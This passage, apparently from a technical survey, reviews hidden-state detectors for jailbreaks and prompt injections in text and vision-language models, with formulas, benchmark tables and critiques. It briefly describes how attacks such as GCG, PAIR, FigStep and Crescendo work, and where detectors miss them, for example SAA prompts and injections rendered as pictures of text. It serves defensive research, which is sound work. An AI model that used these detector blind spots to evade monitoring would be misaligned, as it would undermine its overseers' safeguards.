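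MLPM, the detector by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, uses harmful examples openly. At each layer it measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distances d₀ and d₁ to the harmless and harmful means, with one covariance matrix for both groups. If both groups are Gaussian and equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prompt is harmful:

P = exp(−½ d₁²) / ( exp(−½ d₀²) + exp(−½ d₁²) )

This is the standard formula of Gaussian discriminant analysis. The paper prints exp(d) in place of exp(−½ d²), which would assign a prompt to the group it is farther from. For a prompt with d₀² = 16 and d₁² = 5, the standard formula gives a probability of 0.996 and the printed one gives 0.15. The minus sign is probably missing only from the text. If it is also missing from the software, the error might still do little harm, because with two groups it turns P into 1 − P, and the next step could compensate with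 weights of the opposite sign and a suitable constant.

That next step combines the layers:

score = σ( w(1) P(1) + w(2) P(2) + … + w(L) P(L) )

Here P(ℓ) is the probability from layer ℓ, w(ℓ) is its weight, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. MLPM learns the weights from labelled prompts by minimising its prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If two neighbouring layers provide nearly the same information, keeping both adds little accuracy, so the penalty tends to push one weight to zero. The detector can then skip that layer.

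The researchers trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a labelled dataset that includes sophisticated jailbreaks, and tested it on eight datasets. Its average F1 score, out of 100, was 88.3 on Llama, 86.0 on Qwen3, 87.6 on Mistral and 90.2 on OLMo 2. These scores were 1.6 to 3.8 points above the better of two earlier detectors that also use hidden states, and roughly level with the best guard classifier. MLPM flagged about 1 per cent of harmless prompts.

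Seven of the eight test collections were not in the training data, so they give some idea of how well MLPM handles unfamiliar prompts. On Llama, F1 was 88.0 on the WildGuardMix test set, 94.7 on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, 72.9 on OpenAI's moderation data and 69.2 on ToxicChat. F1 also falls when harmful prompts are rare, so the low values do not necessarily mean that MLPM failed to generalise. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, F1 is 92 if half the prompts are harmful, but only 69 if 1 in 15 is. Collections may also define harm differently from the training data.

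Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report that 1,000 training prompts are enough for MLPM to match guard classifiers. With so few prompts, MLPM depends heavily on its ridge-type correction. Like shrinkage, this correction moves each layer's score towards a simple comparison of distances to the two means. The result suggests that this comparison captures much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

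### Harmfulness or the source of the prompts

LatentBiopsy's test and most of T3's tests drew harmless and harmful prompts from different collections, so a high AUROC may partly reflect differences between the collections other than harmfulness.

T3's test on OR-Bench reduces this problem because the reference set and both the harmless and harmful test prompts came from the same benchmark. T3 achieved an AUROC of 0.911 with the mixture and 0.934 with the SVM, and caught about three-quarters of the harmful prompts at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It therefore does not depend entirely on differences between collections. But Ganguly and colleagues gave it 3,500 of the benchmark's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and an operator would first have to collect such prompts.

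FrameShield's test controls for wording in another way, since many of its harmless goals appear in the same kinds of story as the harmful ones. This may partly explain FrameShield's modest accuracy. MLPM's F1 of 97.4 on XSTest, using Llama, is the most encouraging result with lookalikes, but MLPM learned from labelled harmful prompts. A stricter test for detectors fitted only to harmless prompts would use pairs with almost the same wording, like those Hua and colleagues used to choose their layers.

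## Benchmark tests of nearest-neighbour detectors on text

Nearest-neighbour detectors compare a new prompt with individual stored prompts, not with a summary of them, so their results depend directly on what the operator stores. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, stores plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks.

### How MTK turns distances into an alarm

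MTK's 800 harmless references include 600 everyday instructions, 300 each from the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. The other 200 are harmless prompts from OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones. They include only prompts that the model had answered, because a prompt that the model refuses already looks harmful in the model's hidden states. Of the 800 harmful references, 600 come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, and 100 each from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

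Suppose the reference set held only six prompts, and MTK averaged the ranks of the two nearest harmless ones instead of ten. A role-play jailbreak asks for bomb-making instructions. At one middle layer, its distances to the stored prompts might be:

| Rank | Stored prompt | Kind | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for bomb-making instructions | harmful | 1.0 |
| 2 | Request for help with a poisoning | harmful | 1.4 |
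| 3 | "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" | harmless | 1.9 |
| 4 | Request for malware | harmful | 2.3 |
| 5 | "How do I make a cake?" | harmless | 2.6 |
| 6 | "Put this menu into French." | harmless | 4.0 |

The two nearest harmless prompts have ranks 3 and 5, so the layer's value is 4. For a question about bread, the two nearest prompts would probably both be harmless, giving 1.5, the lowest possible value. If the jailbreak's two nearest prompts at a deeper layer were also harmless, its value there would be 1.5 too. Its sequence over the two layers would then be 4, 1.5, while the bread question's would be 1.5, 1.5.

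Tehabsim and colleagues rewrite the value at each layer as

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

where mⱼ is the number of harmful references closer to the new prompt than its j-th nearest harmless one. In the example, this gives 1.5 + (2 + 3)/2 = 4. With the full reference set and k = 10, the value can range from 5.5 to 805.5.

MTK then fits an isolation forest to the sequences of harmless prompts. The forest consists of 500 random trees, each built from a sample of up to 512 sequences. To grow a tree, the program picks a layer at random and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest at that layer. It keeps splitting each part in the same way, which soon isolates any sequence with an extreme value at some layer. The usual anomaly score is

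s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the sequence and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, about 11.6 for 512 sequences. A sequence isolated after 5 splits would score 0.74, and one that took 12 would score 0.49. The operator then calibrates the threshold on harmless prompts.

### Results on ten attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each attack, they sampled 500 jailbreaks and compared them with 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the AUROC.

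| Attack | Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreak templates | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.957 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into parts | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| IJP | Jailbreaks collected online | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| JailJudge | Prompts from a jailbreak benchmark | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
| GCG | Optimised suffix | 0.929 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.957 |
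| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by a second model | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| PAP | Persuasive paraphrase | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.924 | 0.895 |
| SAA | Fixed template with a searched suffix | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.835 |
| TAP | Rewriting with a tree search | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Zulu | Translation | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| **Mean** | | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| **Best competitor's mean** | | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.848 | 0.895 |

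MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 cases. Its scores also varied less across attacks than those of its seven competitors, several of which did well on one attack and worse than chance on another. SelfDefend, which uses a separate GPT-3.5 model to judge the prompt, was the best competitor on the first three models, and HiddenDetect was the best on Vicuna.

Zhang and colleagues report detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates only for GCG attacks. MTK detected 93 per cent of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 74 per cent at 1 per cent and 19 per cent at 0.1 per cent. HiddenDetect detected 83, 52 and 3 per cent at the same rates. Zhang and colleagues also report that MTK raised few false alarms on lookalikes and detected attacks optimised against it well. However, Tehabsim and colleagues found much lower detection rates at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate when they calibrated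 MTK on real user prompts.

Zhang and colleagues made their jailbreaks from AdvBench's 520 requests, 100 of which are also among MTK's harmful references. Unless they excluded those 100 from the test, about one jailbreak in five disguised a request that MTK had stored in plain form. This overlap probably doesn't explain the results, because the AUROC on Llama 2 was higher when all harmful references came from PKU-SafeRLHF and all harmless ones from Dolly (0.929) than when the harmful ones came from AdvBench (0.879).

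### How the choice of references affects MTK

The harmless half of the reference set also matters. With PKU-SafeRLHF as the harmful source, the AUROC was 0.929 when the harmless source was Dolly, 0.905 with Alpaca and 0.818 with UltraChat, a collection of long conversations. Across all the pairings of sources that Zhang and colleagues tried, the AUROC averaged 0.880, well below the results with the default mixture, so a varied reference set seems to help.

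More reference prompts do not always improve detection. With 200 prompts of each kind, MTK's average AUROC over three attacks on Llama 2 was 0.838. It rose to 0.938 with 800 of each, then fell to 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600. The paper describes "marginal gains" beyond 800, but the average fell. Replacing the isolation forest with a one-class SVM lowered the average from 0.938 to 0.878, and a PCA-based detector reached only 0.814. If MTK's settings were chosen using these tests, the main results are somewhat too favourable, because they include the same three attacks.

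Results can also depend on individual reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference set from the same sources while keeping the test prompts and the forest's random choices fixed. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across draws. On Llama 2, they traced part of MTK's success at ranking SAA to three badly formatted PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, which were in the harmful half of the reference set and often ranked close to SAA prompts. Replacing them with ordinary harmful requests lowered the AUROC. An operator should therefore inspect the stored prompts and test several random draws before relying on one.

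### Do jailbreaks drift towards harmless prompts?

Zhang and colleagues attribute MTK's success to a change in the jailbreak's nearest neighbours as the prompt passes through the model. In their account, the harmful request dominates at first and places the prompt near harmful references. The text around the request then gains influence, and the prompt moves towards harmless ones.

The paper illustrates this with AutoDAN prompts, comparing the rank of the nearest harmless reference with that of the nearest harmful one. The jailbreaks were closest to harmful prompts at about layers 16 to 20 and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. Some moved back and forth between the two groups several times. Elsewhere, the paper places the harmful phase in the shallow layers, which is not entirely consistent with this result.

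The benchmark results do not test this explanation, because an isolation forest ignores the order of the layers. If the 32 values of every prompt were shuffled in the same way, the forest would work just as well. It would also flag a jailbreak that drifted in the opposite direction, as long as harmless prompts rarely did so.

SAA does not fit the explanation well. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, Tehabsim and colleagues found that SAA prompts had fewer harmful references ranked ahead of their nearest harmless neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did. By MTK's measure, these jailbreaks look more harmless than harmless prompts. The forest can still score them as anomalous because it responds to any unusual sequence, including one with unusually low ranks. MTK is therefore better described as detecting unusual neighbourhoods than as measuring harmful intent.

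### Storing known attacks and searching them

Another approach is to fill the reference set with known attacks. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, store about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, some with images. The malicious ones include jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in content that an application passes to the model, such as a web page. At each layer, SALLIE finds the k nearest examples and computes the share that are malicious:

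p(ℓ) = (malicious examples among the k nearest) / k

SALLIE finds a prompt's k nearest neighbours at each layer in a range and averages the share that are malicious over those layers. For text on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it uses k = 3 and 17 layers, so it checks 51 neighbours in total and raises an alarm if about 31 or more are malicious.

To compare SALLIE with Hua and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector, the researchers ran that detector themselves with the same stored data. They set every threshold to allow at most 0.1 per cent false alarms on a validation set. The table shows the results on the text part of the test set, where the harmful requests come from StrongREJECT.

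| Model | Detector | Harmful requests detected | Injections detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SALLIE | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 | Hua and colleagues | 69% | 69% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | Hua and colleagues | 83% | 100% | 32% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | Hua and colleagues | 4% | 11% | 7% |

All the false-alarm rates exceed the target, and the highest is more than 300 times the target. Because the rates differ so much, it is hard to say which detector is better on Phi-3.5. The injection results are disappointing for a detector that stores known attacks. SALLIE missed between a quarter and three-quarters of the test injections, even though they came from a collection that also supplied training examples.

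MTK's search takes little computation. Comparing one prompt with 1,600 references at 32 layers takes roughly 0.6 billion arithmetic operations, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion to read a single token. SALLIE has 40 times as many references, and storing their full-length vectors for 17 layers of Gemma 3 would take 2.8 billion numbers. In a configuration for images, the search took about a second on an ordinary processor. Using PCA to reduce each vector from 2,560 numbers to 64 cut the time to less than 50 milliseconds, with almost the same accuracy.

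### Recognising an attack method that is not in storage

People will keep inventing new jailbreak methods, however many attacks an operator stores. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden states can reveal when attacks come from a new method. Its monitor receives a stream containing only attack prompts and checks whether they come from a known method. Ordinary user prompts would also be unlike every known attack, so the monitor would need another detector in front of it to filter them out.

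The monitor, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. It reduces the hidden states to at most 32 numbers with PCA and fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each known attack method.
2. It measures the new prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance to each method and converts it into a p-value: p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (1 + number of calibration prompts).
3. For each method, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts.
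4. It takes the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the known method that best explains the recent prompts.
5. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

If 4 of a method's 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new one, p is 5/100 and −log p is about 3. For prompts that do come from the method, −log p averages about 1. The threshold in the main experiment was 2.56, or a typical p-value of about 0.08. The monitor takes the smallest average because a PAIR prompt will usually be far from GCG's calibration prompts, and that alone doesn't make it new.

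The p-values carry a conformal guarantee. If a new prompt comes from a known method, the probability that its p-value for that method is 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent, and the same holds for any other level. The guarantee doesn't require the hidden states to be Gaussian, but it does require the new prompt and the calibration prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It applies to one prompt at a time and averages over possible calibration samples, so the probability can be higher with an unlucky sample. It doesn't limit false alarms over a whole stream, cover harmless prompts, or ensure that the monitor will detect a new method.

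A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of detecting a new method. The bound depends on how far the new method's average evidence exceeds the threshold for the closest known method, and it is weak in practice. With ten known methods, 100 calibration prompts each and the threshold of 2.39 that the researchers used on shorter streams, the bound rises above zero only when the average of −log p exceeds 4.29, and the largest possible average is 4.62.

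The experiments covered four models and eleven attack methods, including plainly worded requests. Qian and colleagues withheld each method in turn and switched to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8 per cent of streams, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected it in 64.8 per cent. Neither raised an alarm in any of the 1,835 streams from a single known method, and each raised one in less than 1 per cent of streams that switched between known methods.

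Detection was much better for methods far from all the known ones. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known method, measured as the average −log p minus the threshold. This distance uses the same p-values and threshold as the alarm, so a high correlation is partly built in. The low overall detection rates are more informative, because they show that many new methods produce hidden states close to those of some known method.

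On short streams, Persist-3, which converts distances into p-values, detected 46.6 per cent of new methods, while a version that used the raw distance to the nearest stored prompts detected 15.7 per cent. The conversion corrects for some attack methods varying much more than others.

Qian and colleagues also added their monitors to MTK on Llama 2, so that an alarm sent all later prompts in the stream to a stricter check. They counted 1,729 occurrences of jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. MTK alone blocked 39.7 per cent of them, MTK with Persist-3 blocked 47.1 per cent, and MTK with the cumulative monitor blocked 49.7 per cent. These figures assume that the stricter check always works. About 7 of every 100 additional interventions stopped an attack that had originally succeeded.

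### Adding a new attack to the reference set

Once someone has identified a new attack, an operator can store examples of it without retraining the model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, tested how many examples a search needs to find the right attack. They used text embeddings instead of hidden states, and instead of raising an alarm, they showed the model the retrieved examples with suitable refusals. For two of the three attacks tested, nearly all of the four closest matches were correct when the collection held 8 to 16 examples of the attack among up to 50,000 other harmful prompts. Accuracy was lower for requests translated into Marathi, partly because the collection already contained prompts in several languages.

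Finding the new examples is therefore fairly easy, but a detector must also avoid flagging harmless prompts and still detect older attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with MTK. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful references with prompts built like SAA jailbreaks, none of which appeared in the test. They refitted the forest and recalibrated the threshold to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The table gives detection rates for SAA and the other eleven sets of attacks, averaged over three versions of the reference set.

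| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other attacks, before | Other attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On three models, storing jailbreaks let MTK catch most or all SAA prompts, where it had previously missed almost all of them. A new SAA prompt may now have up to 200 similar stored jailbreaks closer to it than its nearest harmless neighbours, which can raise its value at a layer from 5.5 to 205.5. On Mistral, storing jailbreaks made detection worse for SAA and much worse for everything else.

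As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 references with other plain requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. On Llama 2, this lowered detection of the other attacks to 55.5 per cent, so the stored jailbreaks probably did not cause the loss there. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the control had almost no effect, which suggests that storing the jailbreaks lowered detection by about 6 or 7 percentage points. On Mistral, the control lowered detection to 41.7 per cent, far above the 9.5 per cent with stored jailbreaks.

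Plain harmful requests are the better starting point, because MTK's results on unseen attacks were fairly even when it used them. Known jailbreaks are worth adding when a particular attack keeps getting through, but the operator then has to recalibrate the threshold and retest the detector on every other attack. The losses might be smaller if the jailbreaks were added to the plain requests instead of replacing a quarter of them, but Tehabsim and colleagues did not test this.

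## Detecting jailbreaks carried by images

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, each representing part of it. A small network called a projector converts these to the vector size that the language model uses for text tokens. The language model processes the converted vectors and the text tokens as one sequence. Because the hidden state at the last token can contain information from both, a developer can apply the same distance scores to prompts with pictures.

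Harmful content can arrive in several forms:

- Written text: the picture shows the harmful request in words, and the typed prompt contains only an innocent-looking instruction. FigStep, an attack that appears in most of the tests below, works this way.
- Perturbed picture: the attacker changes the pixels slightly, so that the picture looks ordinary to people but makes the model more likely to comply.
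- Split request: the harmful meaning appears only when the model combines picture and text. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a weapon with the question "How to assemble this?"

A filter that reads only the typed text has little evidence of harm to detect in any of these cases. Pictures also seem to weaken the model's own defences. Jiang and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of a model signalled refusal. The signal was weaker and peaked in later layers for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and adding a generated picture delayed the peak further. Attacks with later peaks succeeded more often.

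### Similarity to refusal words

HiddenDetect, the detector that Jiang and colleagues built on this signal, stores words instead of prompts. They collected words that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and added others that ranked among the five most probable next tokens at some layer. For a new prompt, HiddenDetect converts the last-token state at each layer into a vector h(ℓ) with one score for every token in the vocabulary. It compares this with a vector r that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 everywhere else:

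F(ℓ) = h(ℓ) · r / ( ‖h(ℓ)‖ ‖r‖ )

Suppose the vocabulary were only "sorry", "cannot", "sure" and "cake". If a layer's scores for these words were 3, 2, 1 and 1, its similarity to the refusal vector would be 0.91. Scores of 1, 0, 3 and 2 would give a similarity of 0.19. HiddenDetect adds up the similarities over a range of layers, which the researchers chose using six harmful and six harmless prompts. For LLaVA, they chose layers 16 to 29. Using all layers instead lowered the AUROC on FigStep images from 0.830 to 0.640.

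In the main tests, the AUROC on LLaVA was 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench, a collection of image attacks, and 0.846 for FigStep images. On Qwen-VL the figures were 0.910 and 0.764. The harmless prompts came from MM-Vet, a set of general questions about pictures.

Other researchers got worse results with text in images. Hua and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.577 for FigStep on LLaVA. When Azov and colleagues set a strict threshold, HiddenDetect caught none of their FigStep images. This is probably because HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken those signs.

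### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress a vector into fewer numbers and rebuild the original from them. If it is trained only on hidden states from harmless prompts, it should rebuild the hidden states of similar prompts well and others badly. The rebuilding error then serves as an anomaly score, much like the subspace residual, but an autoencoder can also fit data that lies on a curved surface.

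JailDAM applies this idea to embeddings from CLIP, a separate model that places pictures close to texts that describe them. In Hua and colleagues' version, the autoencoder takes 768 numbers for the text and 768 for the picture and compresses them to 128. An operator can use JailDAM without access to the guarded model's hidden states. Its main weakness is that unfamiliar kinds of harmless pictures, such as medical images, can produce errors as large as attacks do.

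Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, apply an autoencoder to the guarded model's own states. Their detector, LoD, works as follows:

1. At each layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The probes learn from 100 pairs of harmless and plainly harmful inputs, with no jailbreaks among them.
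2. LoD keeps the layers whose probes are more than 90 per cent accurate.
3. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the resulting lists of probabilities for 320 harmless inputs.
4. LoD flags a new input if the rebuilding error exceeds a threshold.

LoD's performance depends heavily on its probes. When the researchers gave the autoencoder raw hidden states from all layers instead of the probes' probabilities, the AUROC fell to between 0.151 and 0.483, depending on the model. LoD is therefore one-class only in its second stage, the autoencoder.

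Across five attacks on three models, LoD had an average AUROC of 0.9999 when the harmless test questions came from SEED-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. With the more varied MM-Vet2, the averages were 0.980 on LLaVA, 0.982 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.968 on CogVLM. HiddenDetect's averages with SEED-Bench ranged from 0.676 to 0.941. It did worse than chance on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL against MML, an attack that encodes the request and spreads it across picture and text.

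The training data may partly explain why LoD did so well with SEED-Bench. The harmless examples came from GQA, another set of questions about pictures, while the harmful ones were AdvBench requests with generated pictures. Probes could separate the two groups by sentence form alone, and SEED-Bench questions resemble the harmless group.

The choice of harmless questions matters even more once there is a threshold. Liang and colleagues set theirs so that 10 per cent of about 200 harmless calibration questions exceeded it. Judging by the F1 scores, the false-alarm rates on SEED-Bench were only about 1 to 3 per cent. But on MM-Vet2, the average error of harmless questions was above the threshold on all three models (on LLaVA, for example, it was 0.107 against a threshold of 0.075). A few extreme values can raise an average, but the reported spread implies that at least 13 per cent of the questions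 exceeded the threshold on CogVLM. The real share is probably much higher, because that minimum assumes an unusually favourable distribution.

### A near-perfect score on an easy test

Hua and colleagues ran two very simple detectors on JailDAM's test and showed that a high AUROC can mean little. They fitted both to 414 harmless prompts from MM-Vet-v2, using no harmful examples and no learned projection. One measured the Mahalanobis distance and the other measured the distance to the three nearest neighbours. The harmless test prompts were the remaining fifth of MM-Vet-v2, and the attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K.

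The vectors came either from layer 16 of LLaVA or from FLAVA, a general-purpose model that embeds text and images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | Source of vectors | All attacks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailbreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | LLaVA | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis | FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
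| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |

The plain Mahalanobis detector beat every specialised method, with an AUROC of 0.9936. But all the harmless prompts, in both training and testing, came from one collection, MM-Vet-v2. A detector that had only learned to recognise that collection would do equally well, and it would also flag harmless prompts from elsewhere, such as a text-only question about baking a cake.

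A plot of the hidden states along their two main directions of variation supports this explanation. The harmless and harmful prompts in this test formed clearly separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped substantially when Hua and colleagues added more collections of prompts. For example, the harmless text instructions from Alpaca overlapped with both FigStep and AdvBench.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of MTK on images. They replaced MTK's text references with 300 harmless prompts paired with pictures, including 50 lookalikes, and 300 AdvBench requests paired with matching generated pictures. The harmless test prompts all came from MM-Vet, and the attacks came from the same three sources as in Hua and colleagues' test. The average AUROC was 0.940 on LLaVA and 0.924 on Qwen-VL.

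These figures are lower than the plain Mahalanobis detector's, but MTK had the harder task because its harmless references came from different collections than the test prompts. The results still show only that MTK can separate attacks from one kind of harmless prompt.

### A harder mixture

Hua and colleagues then built a test with text and pictures in both the harmful and the harmless examples. None of the three sources of harmless examples appeared in training.

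| | Harmless, text only | Harmless, with picture | Harmful, text only | Harmful, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 782 | 218 | 450 | 550 |
| Test | 550 | 450 | 550 | 350 |

The harmful test pictures were 200 perturbed images and 150 FigStep images. The training data included two other attack types from JailbreakV-28K, but no FigStep images.

They call the Mahalanobis version of their contrastive detector MCD and the nearest-neighbour version KCD. Both use the learned projection to 256 numbers, a three-layer network whose training minimises

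α [ Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + Σ max(0, m − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖) ] + β max(0, M − ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖)

Here zᵢ is the projected vector of prompt i, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the harmless and harmful averages. The first sum covers pairs of prompts from the same dataset, and the second covers pairs from different datasets. If m were 10, a pair from different datasets would add 3 to the total at distance 7 and nothing at distance 12. The last term applies the same rule to the two averages, with M in place of m.

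The best weights were α = 1 and β = 5. Without the last term, MCD's AUROC on LLaVA fell from 0.988 to 0.906, and without the two sums it fell to 0.924.

The table shows results for the three layers that Hua and colleagues selected for each model. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, and the ranges cover the three layers.

| Model | Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
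|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | KCD | 0.964–0.977 | 94–95% | 10–17% |
| LLaVA | MCD | 0.974–0.986 | 96–97% | 15–20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | KCD | 0.961–0.963 | 96–97% | 18–23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MCD | 0.971–0.981 | 95–98% | 24–25% |
| InternVL3 | KCD | 0.925–0.930 | 97–98% | 16–22% |
| InternVL3 | MCD | 0.950–0.962 | 95–98% | 17–20% |

MCD reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on LLaVA and Qwen, but at the chosen thresholds it blocked between a seventh and a quarter of harmless prompts. Hua and colleagues did not report separate results for FigStep, the attack type they had held out. FigStep made up 150 of the 900 harmful prompts, so a detector could miss many FigStep images and still have a high overall detection rate. At layer 16 of LLaVA, MCD would have caught about 83 per cent of FigStep images and KCD about 65 per cent even if every attack they missed was a FigStep image.

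The false-alarm rate also varied between runs. At layer 16 of LLaVA, KCD averaged 10.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points and a rate of 1.7 per cent in its best run. MCD averaged 15.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. MCD's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it ranked the prompts about equally well in every run, but the threshold fell at different points in the ranking.

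Hua and colleagues set the threshold on held-out training data to balance detections against false alarms. They suggest that an operator could instead calibrate to a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, and they expect detection to remain high because the AUROC is high. A high AUROC alone does not guarantee this. If 1.4 per cent of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUROC would be 0.986, but a detector limited to 1 per cent false alarms would detect no attacks. MCD's AUPRC of 0.988, which reflects high precision across detection rates, rules out this extreme case. The paper does not report the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

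Both detectors add little processing time. LLaVA took 0.638 seconds to process a prompt before it began to answer. KCD added 0.026 seconds (about 4 per cent) and MCD added 0.036 seconds (about 5.5 per cent). The projection took up most of the added time.

### The guarded model's states or general-purpose embeddings

Hua and colleagues conclude that a good detector needs the guarded model's own hidden states. On the harder mixture, two simple classifiers using FLAVA embeddings had AUROCs of 0.598 and 0.617, while MCD reached 0.986 using LLaVA's hidden states. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden states, because the FLAVA classifiers used k-means clustering and logistic regression, without MCD's learned projection or contrastive distances.

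The results with CLIP suggest that the scoring method matters a great deal. JailDAM's AUROC on the harder mixture was 0.789. Hua and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on harmful examples and subtracted its error from the error of the one trained on harmless examples, which raised the AUROC to 0.915 with the same CLIP embeddings. This was slightly higher than HiddenDetect's 0.901 on LLaVA, although HiddenDetect uses the guarded model's own states. It was slightly lower than KCD's 0.925 to 0.930 on InternVL3.

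The easier test gives the fairest comparison because the same detectors ran on both kinds of vector. LLaVA's states scored higher than FLAVA's embeddings with both Mahalanobis distance (0.994 against 0.977) and nearest neighbours (0.964 against 0.887). Using the guarded model's states therefore probably helps, but by less than FLAVA's 0.6 on the harder mixture suggests. A convincing test would also apply the projection and both contrastive scores to FLAVA and CLIP embeddings.

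### Setting a threshold for pictures

Azov and colleagues also compared their nearest-neighbour detector, SALLIE, with KCD on images. As with text, they chose the settings for each model on validation data, allowing at most 0.1 per cent false alarms. The test contained 646 image attacks, all either FigStep jailbreaks or prompt injections. The figures for KCD are averages over three training runs.

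| Model | Detector | Jailbreaks detected | Injections detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Phi-3.5 | KCD | 99% | 99% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | SALLIE | 76% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | KCD | 100% | 85% | 34% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | KCD | 29% | 11% | 1% |

Neither detector reliably stayed within the limit on new data. SALLIE's thresholds also varied widely between models. On Phi-3.5 it raised an alarm if about five or six of the 88 neighbours it examined were malicious, while on Gemma 3 it needed about 178 of 187.

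Azov and colleagues sometimes got better results with a simpler procedure, in which they used settings chosen jointly for Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3 and adjusted only the threshold for each model. On Phi-3.5, this raised F1 on pictures from 0.96 to 0.99, with no false alarms. On Gemma 4, which had played no part in choosing the settings, adjusting the threshold raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.98. On Gemma 3, however, F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.83 after the full search.

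SALLIE's results on Gemma 3 also varied widely between benchmarks, which its average obscures. With the fully searched settings, it caught 99 per cent of the injections from one benchmark but missed all 140 from another, in which the researchers had turned typed instructions into pictures of text. The training data contained no pictures with this layout. When the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead of using the last one, SALLIE caught 76 per cent of the 140 injections, but the same change produced false-alarm rates above 80 per cent on typed prompts.

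## Attacks spread over many turns, long prompts or many requests

Most of the detectors described so far score each prompt separately. Attackers have three ways to exploit this:

- Many turns: the conversation opens with a harmless question, and each later message goes slightly further. Crescendo, an automated attack of this kind, builds on the model's own answers. The last message may only ask for the previous answer in a different format, which looks harmless by itself.
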